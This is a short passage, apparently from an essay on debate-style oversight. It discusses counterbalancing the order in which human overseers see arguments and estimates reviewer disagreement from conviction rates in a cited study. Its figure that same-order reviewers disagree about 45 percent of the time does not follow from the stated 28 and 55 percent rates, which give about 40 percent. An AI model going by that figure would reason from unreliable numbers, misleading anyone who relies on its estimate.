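Software could also counterbalance order by showing half of the overseers one arrangement and half the other. Like randomizing the order of a debate, this would balance the effect of order across all the verdicts without removing it from any single one. Giving every case to two people in opposite orders doubles the reviewing work, and the results are harder to interpret than those of the same test on an AI judge, because people also disagree for other reasons. At the conviction rates from Engel's second study (28 percent with the defense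 last and 55 percent with the prosecution last), two people reading in opposite orders would disagree about 52 percent of the time, but two people reading in the same order would still disagree about 45 percent of the time. A split between two reviewers would therefore be weak evidence that order had decided the case.
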